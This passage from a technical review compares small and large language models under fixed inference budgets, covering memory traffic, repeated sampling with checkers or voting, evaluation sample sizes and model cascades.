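When a single user runs a model, the weights are read for that user's request alone, and a small model again reads much less memory per token than a large one. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to this case. The table shows the average memory read per token over a 32,000-token answer, using the sizes given earlier.

| Qwen3 model | One request alone | One of many requests (cache only) |
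|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3.0 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 4B | 10.3 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 14B | 30.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 32B | 68 GB | 4 GB |

When serving one request, the 14B model reads about three times as much data from memory per token as the 4B model, but in a large batch it reads only 1.1 times as much. A single user can also generate several samples in parallel, so the weights are read once per step for all of them. Generating ten answers in parallel with the 4B model takes about as much memory traffic as generating one with the 14B model, although ten full KV caches take up 45 GB.

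The difference is even greater for short answers. A 3B model writing ninety 64-token answers in parallel reads about 6.4 GB from memory per step, while a 70B model writing one answer reads 140 GB. The extra samples therefore add almost no time until arithmetic becomes the limit, at about 280 simultaneous answers on a B200.

*SnowballCost* (2026) confirms that the squared term has little effect on a single request. A 256,000-token answer from Qwen3-235B-A22B took only 1.31 times as long as predicted by a straight line fitted to answers of normal length. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 1.37 at 118,000 tokens.

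A single chip can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME25 under a fixed limit on the combined size of weights and cache. They varied the reasoning length and stored the weights at 4, 8 or 16 bits. Below about 8 GB, a larger model was generally better than longer reasoning. For example, the 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000, and by their figures both need about 3.9 GB. Above 10 GB, the best settings used more than 20,000 tokens. Majority voting was a good use of memory only for models whose weights took at least 4.2 GB, the size of the 4B model at 8 bits.

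Their threshold and the best size in their timings are both far below 14B. On an A100 chip with 80 GB of memory, the 4B model at 8 or 16 bits consistently gave the best balance of speed and accuracy, whether the chip handled one request or as many as it could hold. The batch size probably explains much of the difference from Sadhukhan and colleagues. With 30,000-token answers and 16-bit weights, the chip has room for about 17 requests to the 4B model or 11 to the 14B model. Because so few requests share each read of the weights, generating a 14B token still requires reading about twice as much data from memory as generating a 4B token.

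A smaller model with more precise weights sometimes beat a larger, more compressed one. On AIME25, the 8B model at 8 bits beat the 14B model at 4 bits, which takes slightly more memory. The 32B model at 4 bits did worse than both the 14B model at 8 bits and the 8B model at 16 bits. On GPQA-Diamond, which depends more on knowledge, 4-bit weights were usually the best choice. A user with limited memory may therefore want the smaller, more precise model for mathematics and the larger, compressed one for factual questions.

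### When the small model writes more

The comparisons so far assume a fixed answer length, but a small model may write far more than a large one. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 200 problems: 100 in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science. Results added in 2026 cover the Qwen3.5 family. The FLOPs column gives each model's average number of output tokens times twice its number of active parameters.

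| Qwen3.5 model | Active parameters | Accuracy | Average output tokens | Trillion FLOPs per question | Price of all 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | 2,092 | $3.50 |
| 35B-A3B | 3B | 46.0% | 43,364 | 260 | $8.70 |
| 122B-A10B | 10B | 53.5% | 23,554 | 471 | $9.80 |
| 397B-A17B | 17B | 67.5% | 26,178 | 890 | $12.30 |

The 9B model used about 2.3 times the parameter FLOPs of the 397B model and solved less than a third as many problems. The two models are closer in size than their names suggest, because the 397B model has only 17 billion active parameters. The 35B model, with 3 billion active, did best for its compute, with twice the 9B model's accuracy on an eighth of the FLOPs.

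Du and colleagues conclude that a wordy small model can cost more to run than a large one. That holds here for FLOPs but not for price. The 9B model's whole run cost less than a third as much as the 397B model's, and each correct answer cost about 8 cents, compared with 9 for the larger model.

The test probably exaggerates the difference in length, because Du and colleagues chose the problems on which token counts varied most between models and had every model take the most likely token at each step. The 9B model averaged 200,282 tokens on the mathematics problems for an accuracy of 9%, which suggests that it often got stuck repeating itself. It was less extreme on the other two subjects, but still used 1.3 times the FLOPs of the 397B model on programming and 1.6 times on science, with lower accuracy on both.

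Training can shorten the reasoning of small models. Du and colleagues averaged the parameters of two versions of Qwen3 4B, one trained for long reasoning and one for direct answers, giving the reasoning version a weight of 60%. The averaged model generated 56% fewer tokens than the reasoning version, and its accuracy fell only from 22% to 20%. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty cut a distilled 7B model's output by 43% and raised its accuracy by one percentage point.

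### Open reasoning models and newer results

Small reasoning models look much better in a December 2025 comparison. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) ran 19 open models on GSM8K, MATH500, AIME25, GPQA-Diamond and another mathematics competition. Each model answered each question once. They counted the FLOPs for parameters and attention, but not memory reads, and then looked for the frontier, the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and compute.

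Mixture-of-experts models led the frontier, especially on the harder tests. Prucs and colleagues also report that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could match models above 30 billion at lower cost by reasoning for longer. Their list doesn't support that comparison well, because its largest dense model has 27 billion parameters and its only 30B model has about 3 billion active. Differences in training also complicate the comparison. The version of Qwen3 4B trained for long reasoning scored 76.7% on AIME25, while Gemma 3 27B, which had no such training, scored 26.7%.

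Within the Qwen3 family, the reasoning version of the 30B mixture-of-experts model scored 83.3%, solving two more problems than the 4B model. Although it is larger in total, it has fewer active parameters and so used fewer FLOPs per token. The 4B result still shows that a small model can do well on competition problems when it samples at a suitable temperature. Prucs and colleagues also applied a small repetition penalty, which may have prevented the kind of looping that probably hurt the 9B model in OckBench.

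Accuracy along their frontier levelled off on every test, below $10^{16}$ FLOPs per question on GSM8K and MATH500 and at considerably more on AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond. They also found that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones.

Models from 2026 show the same pattern. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens on correct runs and 63,000 on incorrect ones. At those averages, a model that is right 80% of the time would write about 32,000 tokens per problem, and one that is right 40% of the time about 48,000. A weaker model may therefore write more simply because it fails more often. Cache reads grow with the square of the output length, so its longest failures add the most memory traffic.

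A large model can also save tokens when a checker is available. In *LARK* (2026), published in November, models wrote small programs for graphics chips, called kernels, and proved them correct in Lean. These are the results on the easier set of kernels:

| Model | Active parameters | Kernels proved | Input tokens per proved kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 40B | 79% | 466 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18B | 54% | 2,170 million |
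| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16B | 25% | 1,617 million |

Almost all of these tokens came from resending the conversation to the model at each turn, mostly as cache reads. GLM 5.3 needed fewer turns to finish a proof, so it used less than a third as many tokens per success as either smaller model. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less per proved kernel, at $39 against $73 for GLM 5.3. A user with a fixed dollar budget would get almost twice as many proofs from the smaller model, provided that enough of the kernels were among the quarter it could prove.

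## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six cases differ in the task, how researchers measured the inference budget, and how they chose a final answer. The table gives one main experiment for each case.

| Task | Experiment | Sizes compared | Budget | Selection | Which size did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from retrieved passages | Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 3B and 8B against 70B | FLOPs, without fusion | Fusion | 3B and 8B below about $10^{14}$ FLOPs if the passages were good; 70B if they were poor |
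| Programs with tests | Hassid and colleagues | Code Llama 7B and 13B against 34B and 70B | FLOPs and time | Unit tests | 7B and 13B at every budget on easy problems; 13B at most budgets on hard ones, where 7B kept up only on small budgets |
| Mathematics | Wu and colleagues | Llemma 7B against 34B | FLOPs, without the reward model | Weighted vote | 7B up to about 128 samples, then 34B |
| Short questions answered once | Hakim | At most 10B against at least 70B | One answer each | None | Large models on 715 of 1,485 questions, small ones on 115 |
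| Facts without supporting text | Smith and colleagues | 1B to 405B | One answer each | None | Larger models throughout |
| Long reasoning | Sadhukhan and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B to 32B | FLOPs and memory reads | One long answer, or a perfect checker | 14B and 32B at most useful budgets; with FLOPs alone, each size won somewhere |

A small model is ahead at every budget only in the experiment with unit tests, and there only on the easier problems. Brown and colleagues found the same for short formal proofs.

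### Success rates that vary between questions

A simple model reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose one sample is right with probability $p$, and $p$ varies from question to question. Coverage after $k$ independent samples is then

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the shape of coverage curves with this formula, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses it to relate coverage to cost.

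Predicting the accuracy of voting also requires the probability $w$ of the most common wrong answer to each question. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which $p > w$, by the voting theorem in the section on mathematics. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) gave an early version of this analysis, with only easy and difficult questions. More votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the difficult ones, so overall accuracy could rise and then fall. A small number of questions was enough to estimate the best number of votes.

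A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%, because the wrong samples were split among different answers.

### 113 small answers against one large answer

By the cost formula in the first section, one answer from a 70B model to a 256-token prompt costs as much as 113 answers from a 3B model, if each answer has 64 tokens. Take an invented set of questions with these chances of a right answer:

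| Type of question | Share of questions | Small model, each sample | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Impossible for the small model | 20% | 0 | 0.3 |

The large model scores $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 72\%$. A single sample from the small model scores only 30%. With 113 samples and a perfect checker, the small model scores

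$$0.6\,(1-0.5^{113}) + 0.2\,(1-0.98^{113}) + 0 \approx 0.60 + 0.18 = 78\%.$$

Compared with the large model, it gains 6 points from the easy questions and 6 from the hard ones, but loses 6 on the impossible ones.

With voting, the small model gets about 60% of the questions right. It answers nearly all the easy ones correctly as long as no wrong answer has a probability close to 50%. If the most common wrong answer has a probability of 30%, the right one wins about 99% of the time. On the hard questions, where the right answer appears twice in a hundred samples, some wrong answer will almost certainly appear more often, so voting rejects correct answers that a checker would have found.

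Changing one part of the example at a time shows how easily the small model loses its lead. In the first seven rows, the large model is limited to one answer.

| Change | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect checker) | 78% | 72% |
| Voting instead of a checker | 60% | 72% |
| Checker rejects half of right answers | 74% | 72% |
| Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | 72% | 72% |
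| Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 63% | 72% |
| Chance on hard questions is 0.005, not 0.02 | 69% | 72% |
| 40% easy, 20% hard and 40% impossible | 58% | 60% |
| Budget for two large answers, checker for both models | 79% | 86% |
| Budget for ten large answers, checker for both models | 80% | 99% |

If the checker rejects half of the right answers, the score drops by only four points, but if it accepts 1 wrong answer in 100, the whole lead disappears. On a hard question, 98% of the samples are wrong, so even this strict checker passes about one wrong answer for every two right ones. The calculation assumes that the user keeps the first accepted answer and that the checker is equally good on every question. Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes came mostly from tasks with poor tests, so the real damage is less evenly spread than the calculation assumes.

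The larger budgets help the small model little because it already solves almost every question it can. They allow it 136 and 323 samples, since the large model also reads its prompt only once. This result depends on the small model having no chance on the impossible questions. If it had a 1% chance on each of them, it would score 92% against the large model's 72% at the original budget, and it would still match the large model, at 99%, when the budget allowed ten answers from the large model.

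That may explain why the 8B Llama model had higher coverage on MATH than the larger one at every budget Brown and colleagues tried. Both models reached 98% coverage with 10,000 samples, so each could solve almost every problem, although some of that coverage came from lucky guesses.

The average success rate is a poor predictor of coverage. If the small model had a 30% chance on every question, it would solve practically all of them with 113 samples each. *When More Sampling Hurts* gives a formula for the case where success rates follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. With the same mean and variance as in the example, coverage is 97% instead of the example's 78%, because few questions have a success rate very close to zero.

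### The same pattern in real samples

Brown and colleagues grouped 128 GSM8K problems by how often Llama 3 8B solved them, out of 10,000 samples each:

| Share of samples that were right | Problems |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 |
| 10–25% | 10 |
| 25–75% | 29 |
| 75–100% | 84 |

One 70B answer takes at least as much compute as eight 8B answers. If the success rate in each band is its midpoint, the formula predicts that at least one of eight samples from the 8B model will be correct on about 96% of the problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* reports that the 70B model is right 93% of the time with one sample, so the 8B model should solve more problems if a checker is available, as Brown and colleagues found at equal FLOPs. But the bands are wide, and using their lower ends would reduce the prediction to about 90%, below the 70B model's 93%.

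Without a checker, the order reverses and the 70B model does better. Voting with the 8B model levels off at 87%, six points (about eight problems) below a single answer from the 70B model. On MATH, the 8B model's best result from voting or a reward model was 41%, compared with 48% for a single 70B sample. The invented example therefore shows the right pattern in both respects.

### Four conditions for a small model to win

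The example suggests that a small model can outperform a larger one on the same budget if it can draw many samples with the compute the larger model uses for one answer, each sample has a real chance of being correct, its errors differ from one another, and there is a reliable way to select the right answer. Whether the errors differ matters little with a good checker, which rejects a wrong answer however often it appears, but it is essential for voting, which picks the most common answer.

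Small models do worse on long reasoning because they get too few samples. The small model in the example needs 46 samples to match the larger one. With memory reads counted, a 3B model gets about three 32,000-token attempts for each one from a 70B model, and three samples would give the small model in the example 54%. Even the perfect checker that Sadhukhan and colleagues assumed can't make up for that. The 7B model also got too few samples in mathematics once the reward model's compute counted towards the budget, because scoring used up most of the compute it had saved by being small. Hakim's models answered only once, so the small ones had no extra samples.

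A low chance of success caused several of the other losses. When the passages were poor, the 3B and 8B models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no source for the missing fact. Questions without any passages are the extreme case. Passages raise $p$, and in *NanoKnow* they raised it most for the smallest model. On many programming contest problems, the 8B model's chance was above zero but too small for the number of samples its budget allowed. The same happened to Code Llama 7B on the harder APPS problems.

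In mathematics, the small model, Llemma 7B, stopped improving at large budgets because its wrong answers agreed with each other. More samples no longer changed which answer won the vote, and on the remaining problems the winning answer was wrong.

Selection failed for code without tests, because ranking the programs from Hassid and colleagues' 7B model by probability didn't reliably find the correct ones. It also failed in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, where the tests accepted too many of the weaker models' wrong programs.

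Two cases are harder to classify. In the passage-finding step, the budget allowed many samples from the 7B model. Either the model had almost no chance of recognising some passages, or its samples kept making the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not measure coverage, which would show which explanation is right. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, voting added a few points, far less than the 70B model's lead. Without coverage figures, it is similarly unclear whether the right answers were missing from the samples or present but outvoted.

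### A test on problems of increasing length

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, built a generator of grade-school arithmetic problems with any chosen number of operations. It offers a good test of the model because difficulty rises in known steps. Accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve as problems grew longer. These are the results for one answer on the hardest of the three sets of problems:

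| Model | First length with accuracy below 50% | First length with accuracy below 10% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 operations | 17 | 607 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 30 | 1,205 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 19 | 619 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 40 | 2,016 |

The score is the area under the curve that plots percent accuracy against the number of operations. A score of 607 is therefore equivalent to solving every problem over a range of about six operations and none beyond it.

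Zhou and colleagues then drew repeated samples from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Resampling helped most on problems with few operations and helped less as problems grew longer. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples ($R^2$ above 0.99), so equal gains required exponentially more compute.

The model predicts this straight line. If each operation goes right with the same probability, the chance of solving a problem with $n$ operations is $p = e^{-\lambda n}$ for some constant $\lambda$. With $k$ samples and a perfect checker, the area under the coverage curve is

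$$\int_0^\infty \big[1-(1-e^{-\lambda n})^k\big]\,dn = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k\right) \approx \frac{\ln k + 0.58}{\lambda}.$$

A problem takes roughly $1/p$ attempts to solve, and $1/p$ grows exponentially with the problem's length. Each doubling of the samples, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, therefore adds about $0.69/\lambda$ operations to the length of problem that a model can solve.

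It also predicts most of the decline in benefit as problems get harder. Ten samples raise the chance of success by 70 points when $p$ is 0.23, by 9 points when it is 0.01 and by less than 1 point when it is 0.001. The model predicts little benefit when $p$ is close to 1, but this is consistent with short problems gaining most, because even fairly short ones left plenty of room for improvement. Qwen2.5 7B failed on half the problems with seven operations.

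The formula also gives a rough comparison of model sizes. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy falls by a factor of five between 7 and 19 operations, so $\lambda$ is about 0.13, and the model would need about eight samples to match the 72B model's score. The budget for one 72B answer allows about ten. Llama 3.1 8B would need about three samples to match the 70B model, and the budget for one 70B answer allows nearly nine. Small models should therefore do at least as well on these problems if a perfect checker is available, which is consistent with the coverage results on GSM8K. The estimates of eight and three samples are probably too low, because problems with the same number of operations vary in difficulty.

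### What the model leaves out

The model takes each success rate as given, and parameter count alone doesn't determine it. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) tested many open models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51% |
| Falcon3 7B | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63% |
| Falcon3 10B | 19% |

Three models of the same size differ by up to 52 points, and a 2B model matches one of them and far exceeds another. Answer format may explain part of Falcon3's low score, but differences in training data probably also matter, since Falcon3 7B did about as well as Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. Smith and colleagues found smaller but consistent differences between families, with Llama models above the general trend for their size and Gemma and Qwen models below it. A comparison between a small model from one family and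 a large model from another may therefore reflect training more than size.

The model also assumes that all correct samples are the same string. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a model that operates websites took the action with the most votes at each step. On one benchmark, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one sample per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because samples described the same action in different words and so split the vote. If a right answer with a total probability of 50% is spread evenly over ten wordings, each wording has a probability of only 5% and loses to a wrong answer with a probability of 10%. Grouping answers by meaning before the vote should reduce this problem, but it gave only a small improvement on open-ended text in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*.

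Fusion fits the model least well, because neither coverage nor the vote predicts the accuracy of a fused answer. Yet fusion produced the clearest win for small models without a checker, on a task with retrieved passages. The model can explain why repeated sampling suits that task, since each sample takes little compute and has a high chance of success, but it can't predict how many samples a 3B language model can usefully combine.

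## Choosing a model when inference compute is limited

The four conditions in the previous section help a user decide which model sizes to test. But they depend on success rates, which differ so much between tasks and model families that the user has to measure them on the kind of questions the system will answer.

### Which resource is scarce

The ranking of models can change depending on which resource is measured, so the user should compare them by whichever resource will run out first. In the review *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) warns that FLOPs, tokens, money, energy and waiting time are interchangeable only under assumptions about hardware, batch sizes and prices.

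| Scarce resource | What to measure for each question | What it means for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time | Hours of use times the number of chips, at normal load | Long answers cost small models more than FLOPs suggest |
| Waiting time | Seconds until the final answer, including slow cases | Parallel samples add little, but consecutive attempts add up |
| Money | The amount billed | The provider's rates matter more than parameter counts |
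| Memory | Weights plus KV cache at full answer length | Total parameters count, not just active ones |

Several limits often apply at once. A model that doesn't fit in memory or can't meet a deadline can't be used, however few FLOPs it needs. The user can then compare the remaining models by cost.

### What an answer actually costs

Token prices alone don't show which model will cost less per query. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to assign tool-using tasks to models, lists Qwen3.5 9B at the same input price as GPT-5 nano and a lower output price. In use, the Qwen model cost 29% more per query because it split the same input into about twice as many tokens and also produced more output.

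Agents add another complication, since they resend the conversation at every turn. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) calculates the base cost of a call from four token counts:

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} f + p_{\text{cached}} h + p_{\text{out}}(o + r).$$

Here $f$ is the number of new input tokens, $h$ the number the provider has cached, $o$ the number in the visible reply and $r$ the number of hidden reasoning tokens. The formula matched the logged cost of all 106,662 calls in the check, whereas assuming that $o$ already included the hidden tokens did not. For prompts above 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost $4.00 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones, so resending a 250,000-token conversation cost $0.10 with caching and $1.00 without it.

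The user should also measure each reasoning setting separately. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) ran one model on 30 competition problems, five times each, and found that requesting high effort cost about one cent more per call than leaving the setting out. A small reasoning model may write several times as many tokens as a large one, so the user should record the tokens of failed and unfinished answers too.

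The cost of selection belongs in the same total. Emadi gives an invented example in which each candidate answer has a 20% chance of being right and costs one unit, and the budget is 12 units:

| Selector | Cost per candidate | Picks a right answer if there is one | Candidates | Coverage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.1 | 65% | 10 | 89% | 58% |
| Better | 0.8 | 95% | 6 | 74% | 70% |

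The better selector wins although it leaves room for fewer candidates. The cheap one could never exceed 65%, even with an unlimited budget.

If a published comparison leaves out some of the compute used, Emadi suggests checking whether including it could reverse the result. When two systems are both good enough, the one that appears to use less compute actually uses more if its omitted compute exceeds the other's by more than the reported saving. In the Llemma comparison on MATH500, the 7B model with REBASE appeared to save 29 trillion FLOPs against the 34B model, but its omitted scoring compute was 542 trillion FLOPs higher. The 34B model therefore takes less compute for a user who needs only 42% accuracy.

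### Testing sizes at equal cost

The next step is to give every model the same compute budget on the same questions, counting any compute used for selection. The large model should also be run in a way that makes good use of its budget, for example at its best temperature. Each small model is also worth testing at a fraction of the budget, because its accuracy may already have levelled off by that point.

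A quick check can rule out some small models before the user builds a selector. The user draws as many samples from the small model as the budget allows and compares them with reference answers. If coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, is below the large model's accuracy, only fusion, which combines several samples into a new answer, could make up the difference.

The number of test questions depends on how often the two setups disagree. Let $D$ be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and $\delta$ the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the user needs about

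$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{D - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. The numerator $D - \delta^2$ is the variance of the difference in score on one question, which is 1, 0 or −1.

| Share of questions on which the setups disagree | Questions to detect 5 points | Questions to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 620 | 3,920 |
| 30% | 930 | 5,880 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 7,840 |

Two setups with accuracies of 70% and 75% disagree on 40% of questions if their errors are unrelated. Usually both fail on many of the same hard questions, so they disagree less often, and 600 to 900 questions is a reasonable number for detecting the 5-point difference. If each setup answers different questions, this overlap no longer helps the comparison, and the user needs about 1,250 questions for each setup.

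Many of the experiments described earlier were much smaller. With 50 questions and 20% disagreement, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. With the 30 problems of an AIME competition and 30% disagreement, the difference must be about 25 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that allows for several answers to each question. Repeating the whole procedure on each question reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which more answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. For right-or-wrong scores, it recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two setups disagree. With 620 questions, 20% disagreement and a true difference of 5 points, the better setup alone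 would be right on about 78 questions and the other alone on about 47.

These numbers are minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Comparing more setups also increases the chance that one wins by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on the exam benchmark MMLU and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance. A user who tries several sizes, sample counts and selectors should therefore confirm the winner on new questions.

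Finding no difference between two models doesn't show that the one that uses less compute is as good. If two setups score the same on 620 questions and disagree on 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores runs from 3.5 points worse to 3.5 points better. The user has to decide before comparing them how large a loss is acceptable.

A system with several steps needs a comparison of models at each step. In the 850-unit allocation for retrieved passages, for example, nearly all the compute went to finding the passages, so testing only the answering models would have missed most of the possible savings. The steps also affect one another. Small models answered well only when the passages were good, so changing the search requires testing the answering models again.

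### How the number of queries changes the choice

Some options cost more to build but less to run. Emadi compares two hypothetical systems of equal quality. A large model costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 units per query to run. Building a retrieval system and its index takes only 1,600 units, but each query then costs 0.09. Retrieval therefore costs 3,400 units less to develop but 0.05 units more per query, so it is cheaper overall only for a service that expects fewer than 3,400 / 0.05 = 68,000 queries. This break-even point is sensitive to running costs. It would rise to 170,000 queries if retrieval cost 0.06 units per query. The calculation also leaves out the cost of keeping the index up to date.

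A small model that uses long passages, many samples and a reward model may cost more per query than a large model answering once. Training the reward model also adds to the development cost, which a service with few users may never recover. For someone who buys both models through an API, the price already includes the provider's development costs, so the buyer needs to add only their own setup costs.

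Testing models during development also uses compute. Suppose a small model with resampling uses half as much compute per question as a large model answering once. Running both on 620 questions uses as much compute as 930 answers from the large model. If the small model turns out to be good enough, each later query saves half the compute of a large-model answer, so the savings equal the compute used for testing after 1,860 queries, not counting the work of preparing reference answers.

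### Cascades

A user can use different model sizes for different questions. In a cascade, a small model tries each question first, and a large model takes over if the small one fails or has low confidence in its answer. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points.

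Zhou (not the Zhou who worked on *GSM-∞*), Sviridov and colleagues applied the idea to coding agents in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (November 2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that experts have sorted by how long an experienced engineer would need to fix them. Their small model was GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and their large model was GLM-4.7, with 355 billion.

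| Difficulty | Estimated time for an engineer | Issues | Small model solved | Large model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| Medium | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Hard | Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

Zhou and colleagues ran each model once on every issue and used the recordings to simulate a cascade on the 466 issues for which both models had complete recordings. The small model worked until it finished or reached a time limit. If it ran out of time or its program failed the tests, the large model started from scratch.

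With a limit of 120 minutes, the cascade used 2,160 GPU-hours, 16.4% less than the 2,585 that the large model used alone. On easy issues the saving was 33.5%. The remaining issues account for only 150 of the 425 hours saved, a reduction of about 8.5% on their own cost. (These figures charge each task as if it had its chips to itself, although up to 30 tasks ran at once, so the hours actually used were fewer.)

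The cascade also solved 73.4% of the issues, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone. The difference is about ten issues and could be chance, since each model was run only once. The comparison is also uneven, because the cascade makes a second attempt when the first fails, while the large model alone gets only one. Running the large model again on the issues it failed might have solved more.

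The time limit mattered less than the paper's title suggests. The longest limit tested, 120 minutes, saved the most, and every run in the study already had that limit. The savings depended on knowing which of the small model's programs were wrong, which the simulation determined using the benchmark's own tests. A developer without such tests would accept some wrong programs and lose accuracy.

The average waiting time per issue also rose, from 41.6 minutes to 84.5. A 30-minute limit reduced it to 65.5. A wait that long is acceptable for an agent working overnight, but not for a programmer waiting for each reply.

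Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.2% of issues, more than any other model below 40 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues still chose GLM-4.7-Flash as their small model because the Qwen models took many more turns and used more GPU-hours.

### When a cascade costs more than the large model

Where no tests exist, a system can use the small model's confidence to decide whether to run the large one. Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, measure confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in a written answer, or as the probability of the chosen label in classification. They send the question to the large model if confidence is below a threshold.

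Let $c_s$ be the cost of the small model's attempt, $c_m$ the cost of the large model's answer and $d$ the share of questions passed on. The average cost is

$$c_s + d\,c_m.$$

This exceeds $c_m$, the cost of using the large model for everything, when

$$d > 1 - \frac{c_s}{c_m}.$$

The fraction of questions the small model settles must be larger than the fraction of the large model's compute it uses per question. If its attempt uses 10% as much compute, it has to settle more than 10% of the questions. If it draws many samples and uses 60% as much, it has to settle more than 60%.

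Raising the threshold sends more questions to the large model and never reduces the compute used. Charalampakos and colleagues therefore prove that, of the thresholds that keep errors within the user's limit, the lowest uses the least compute. For classification, they set a separate threshold for each label, because a model can be more reliable on some labels than on others. When these thresholds are set optimally, the small model's extra error relative to the large model is the same at every threshold that isn't at its minimum or maximum.

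They tested the method with the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 and reported compute savings of 16% to 82% on the five datasets in the table, with accuracy equal or close to the 4B model's. Those savings look too high because they are based on measurements in which the 1B model used only 1% to 3.5% as much compute as the 4B model. The rule of two FLOPs per parameter suggests about 25% for prompts and answers of equal length. In the table, the share of questions passed on to the 4B model is calculated from the published savings, and the last column uses the 25% figure.

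| Dataset | Passed to the 4B model | Reported saving | Saving if the 1B model costs 25% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 16% | 82% | 59% |
| Emotion (emotions in text) | 31% | 68% | 44% |
| Fake news | 51% | 46% | 24% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 72% | 27% | 3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 82% | 16% | −7% |

On the last row, the cascade would use more compute than the 4B model alone. The paper also reports such a case. In a translation test, the 4B model used 53% as much compute as the 12B model, so a cascade of the two would break even when it passed 47% of the questions to the 12B model. A comparison policy that passed a random half used 4% more compute than running the 12B model on everything.

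The same condition applies to the coding agents. The small model solved about 44% of the issues and passed the other 56% to the large model. Together they used 84% of the compute that the large model would have used alone. The small model's attempts therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of that baseline, or less if the issues passed on were longer than average. Since the small model solved only 2% of hard issues, trying it first on those almost certainly wastes GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues tested a router that used the experts' difficulty labels to send hard issues directly to the large model. This raised the compute saving only from 16.4% to 17.9%, partly because there were few hard issues.

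A cascade reduces average compute use, which doesn't help if the limit applies to every question. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that each escalation needs a full run of the large model, so a fixed limit per question has to cover both attempts. Costly mistakes also favour the large model. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), sending everything to Qwen3 235B generally beat cascades once a wrong answer cost more than ten cents and the cost of waiting was low enough. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B. It beat Qwen3 235B alone in most scenarios tested, although the 405B model alone was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B.

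### Training a model for repeated sampling

Developers who train their own models can choose the size with later sampling in mind. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule minimizes prediction error for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers already depart from it to reduce that compute. For instance, Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter.

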